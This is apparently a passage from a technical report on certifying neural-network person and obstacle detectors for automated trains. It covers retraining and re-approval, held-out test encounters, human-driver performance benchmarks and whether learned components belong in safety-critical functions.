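A manufacturer that finds its network fails to recognise people in dark coats at dusk will want to retrain it. But an approval covers a particular design, and retraining can change every parameter. The new version may recognise dark coats but become worse at recognising cyclists. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a correction to the door controls doesn't affect the brake calculation. A network isn't divided into separate parts in this way, so the old test results don't automatically apply to the new version.

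This also makes learned components slower to correct than drivers in some situations. Haxthausen and colleagues imagine an attacker shining a light on a switched-off signal. A railway can quickly warn its drivers about this, but to correct a neural network, the manufacturer may have to collect new data, retrain the network, repeat the tests, get the new version certified and update the trains.

Much of this work can be automated. If the manufacturer has kept its recordings, it can run the new version on all 30,000 encounters without staging any of them again. The safe.trAIn partners built such a process. According to Zeller and Schnitzer, however, experts still have to judge some of the results, such as three-dimensional charts of data quality, and an independent assessor has to accept the safety case before the new version enters service.

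Reusing the recordings makes the test results less reliable, however. Once developers have seen which encounters the old version missed, they will tend to correct those, and the new version may then pass without being any better on other encounters. An assessor should therefore ask for some new encounters each time, or keep some of the recordings secret from the developers. A standard could specify how many encounters must be new or secret, and how often the manufacturer may test against the secret ones.

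Like the French railway authority, Haxthausen and colleagues would not let a network learn in service, and they would require a new evaluation after each retraining. The AI Act is somewhat more flexible about systems that continue to learn in use. A provider can describe planned changes at the first assessment, and changes within that plan don't count as substantial modifications. This rule doesn't bind railway authorities directly, but they could use the same idea to approve a retraining procedure in advance, with its tests and limits. This would work well for small corrections, but a new camera or a different type of network would still need a full assessment because too little of the old evidence would still apply.

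### Is the human driver the right yardstick?

Even with perfect measurements, someone would still have to decide how many misses are acceptable. The safe.trAIn partners used the driver's performance as their reference but relied partly on an error rate published in 1993. Several research groups have since tried to measure it directly.

| Study | Design | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wasle, Goralzik and colleagues, in *When Something Is in the Way* | Simulator experiment with professional drivers; online study with a larger group of non-drivers | Reaction time to obstacles along the track |
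| Cogan and Milius, in *Train Driver Visual Performance* | Simulator experiment with 18 active drivers | Reaction time, analysed with a survival model |
| *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation* (2025) | Simulator experiment with 43 drivers and two train protection systems | Reactions to stationary objects of different sizes and contrasts |
| *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) | Public dataset of 711 measurements from controlled experiments | Reaction time and distance to the obstacle |

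Medical researchers use survival models to study how long patients live. Here, a survival model describes how long an obstacle remains unnoticed. Cogan and Milius found that drivers reacted faster at higher speeds and when objects were larger or had more contrast, as did Wasle and colleagues. The effect of the train protection system was unclear.

Drivers also struggle to see dark coats at dusk. A committee could therefore set a separate target for each level of contrast, which would be much better than a single average because a detector would have to match drivers in the dark as well as at noon.

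The German Aerospace Center (DLR) project *ATO-Sense* used drivers' performance as the benchmark for the technical system. Rosic, Stamenkovic and colleagues likewise propose certification criteria meant to make automated trains at least as safe as manually driven ones. Comparison with human drivers is practical because it replaces an abstract number with something researchers can measure.

Simulator results may overstate how well drivers perform, though. The 43 drivers in the study knew that they had to react to objects on the track, while a real driver may see nothing unusual for months. Reaction time also doesn't measure the probability of a miss. Even if drivers had noticed the obstacle in all 711 measurements, and the measurements were independent, this would only support a miss rate below about 0.4 per cent.

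*Analysing Railway Accidents* (Lahneche, Haag and colleagues, 2024) uses accident data instead. Accident records don't show how often a driver stopped in time, so the paper estimates how often obstacles are on the track from accidents at night and in curves, where drivers can't see obstacles early enough. Suppose there are 10 collisions per million kilometres in such places and 2 on straight track by day. If obstacles are equally common in both, drivers prevent 8 out of 10 collisions when they can see. But if obstacles are twice as common by day, drivers prevent 18 out of 20. The result depends on an assumption that accident data can't confirm, whereas a simulator experiment controls what appears on the track. The two methods have different weaknesses, so a target that both supported would be more credible.

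Better measurements would not settle whether matching a driver's performance is good enough. A blind spot in a neural network affects every train that uses it and recurs every evening, whereas one driver's lapse affects one train. Even alert drivers often can't stop in time, so a detector with a longer range could save people whom no driver could, and requiring only equal performance would waste that opportunity. Drivers also do more than watch for people. Haxthausen and colleagues mention that a driver may hear a rail break, which a camera would not detect.

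People may not count every miss equally. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) is subtitled *Not all misses are alike*. Missing someone between the rails is surely worse than missing someone on a platform, but a single miss rate counts both the same. A standard could sensibly require a detector to at least match the driver in each condition, but it shouldn't treat the driver's performance as the upper limit.

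### Certify most of the train, or keep learning out?

Haxthausen and colleagues try to reduce the problem with a design in which conventional software makes all the decisions about movement authority, speed and braking. A manufacturer can have that software certified under the existing railway standards. Learned components only supply information about obstacles, signals, the train's exact position and passengers at the doors. For these components, they would use UL 4600 in addition to the railway standards, because it takes account of mistakes that a network has learned. If a perception system fails, the train slows down, stops or switches to remote or manual control.

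They conclude that freight trains, metros and trams of this kind are certifiable but high-speed passenger trains are not, because they found evidence of reliable obstacle detection only up to 120 km/h. They consider perception that relies on learned components alone currently "not certifiable".

The separation is valuable because it keeps the unfamiliar part small. An assessor can review the braking logic as usual and spend the remaining time on the detector. But most of the obstacles are in the detector. UL 4600 sets no maximum miss rate, and the design again needs a conventional and a learned channel that fail independently. In this report, Haxthausen and colleagues justify that independence mainly by the channels' different ways of working. They also call the evaluation a thought experiment, so no authority has tested the reasoning on a real train.

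A regional passenger train is a harder case than the freight train in the later calculation. If a collision with a car could kill many passengers, the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour. The calculated rate of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ still meets it, but with obstacles equally frequent, the target permits only about one in 83 million to fool all the channels at once, and no test programme will establish that.

The more cautious position is to keep learned components out of high-SIL functions. The grades in EN 50716 support this position, and the AutomatedTrain project uses no AI to detect obstacles. Henon objects that banning new technologies would leave railways with limited or outdated systems.

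*Driving-Over Detection in the Railway Environment* (Herrmann, Chenkov and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of detecting that a train's wheels have run over something. A neural network was right 99.6 per cent of the time on average, against 85 and 88.6 per cent for two conventional methods with fixed thresholds, so the better conventional method made about 28 times as many errors. Spotting a person ahead is a different task, and accuracy doesn't show how many of the errors were misses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a blanket ban on learned components could exclude much more accurate methods.

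A committee that banned machine learning would also still need a test method, representative encounters and a maximum miss rate for whatever replaced it. Reviewers can read the specification for conventional image processing, and engineers can change one part without retraining the rest. But its developers still have to show that it finds people in dark coats, on the line where it will be used, often enough. Gleirscher and colleagues expected neither conventional nor learned image recognition to miss fewer than 2 per cent of obstacles at the time.
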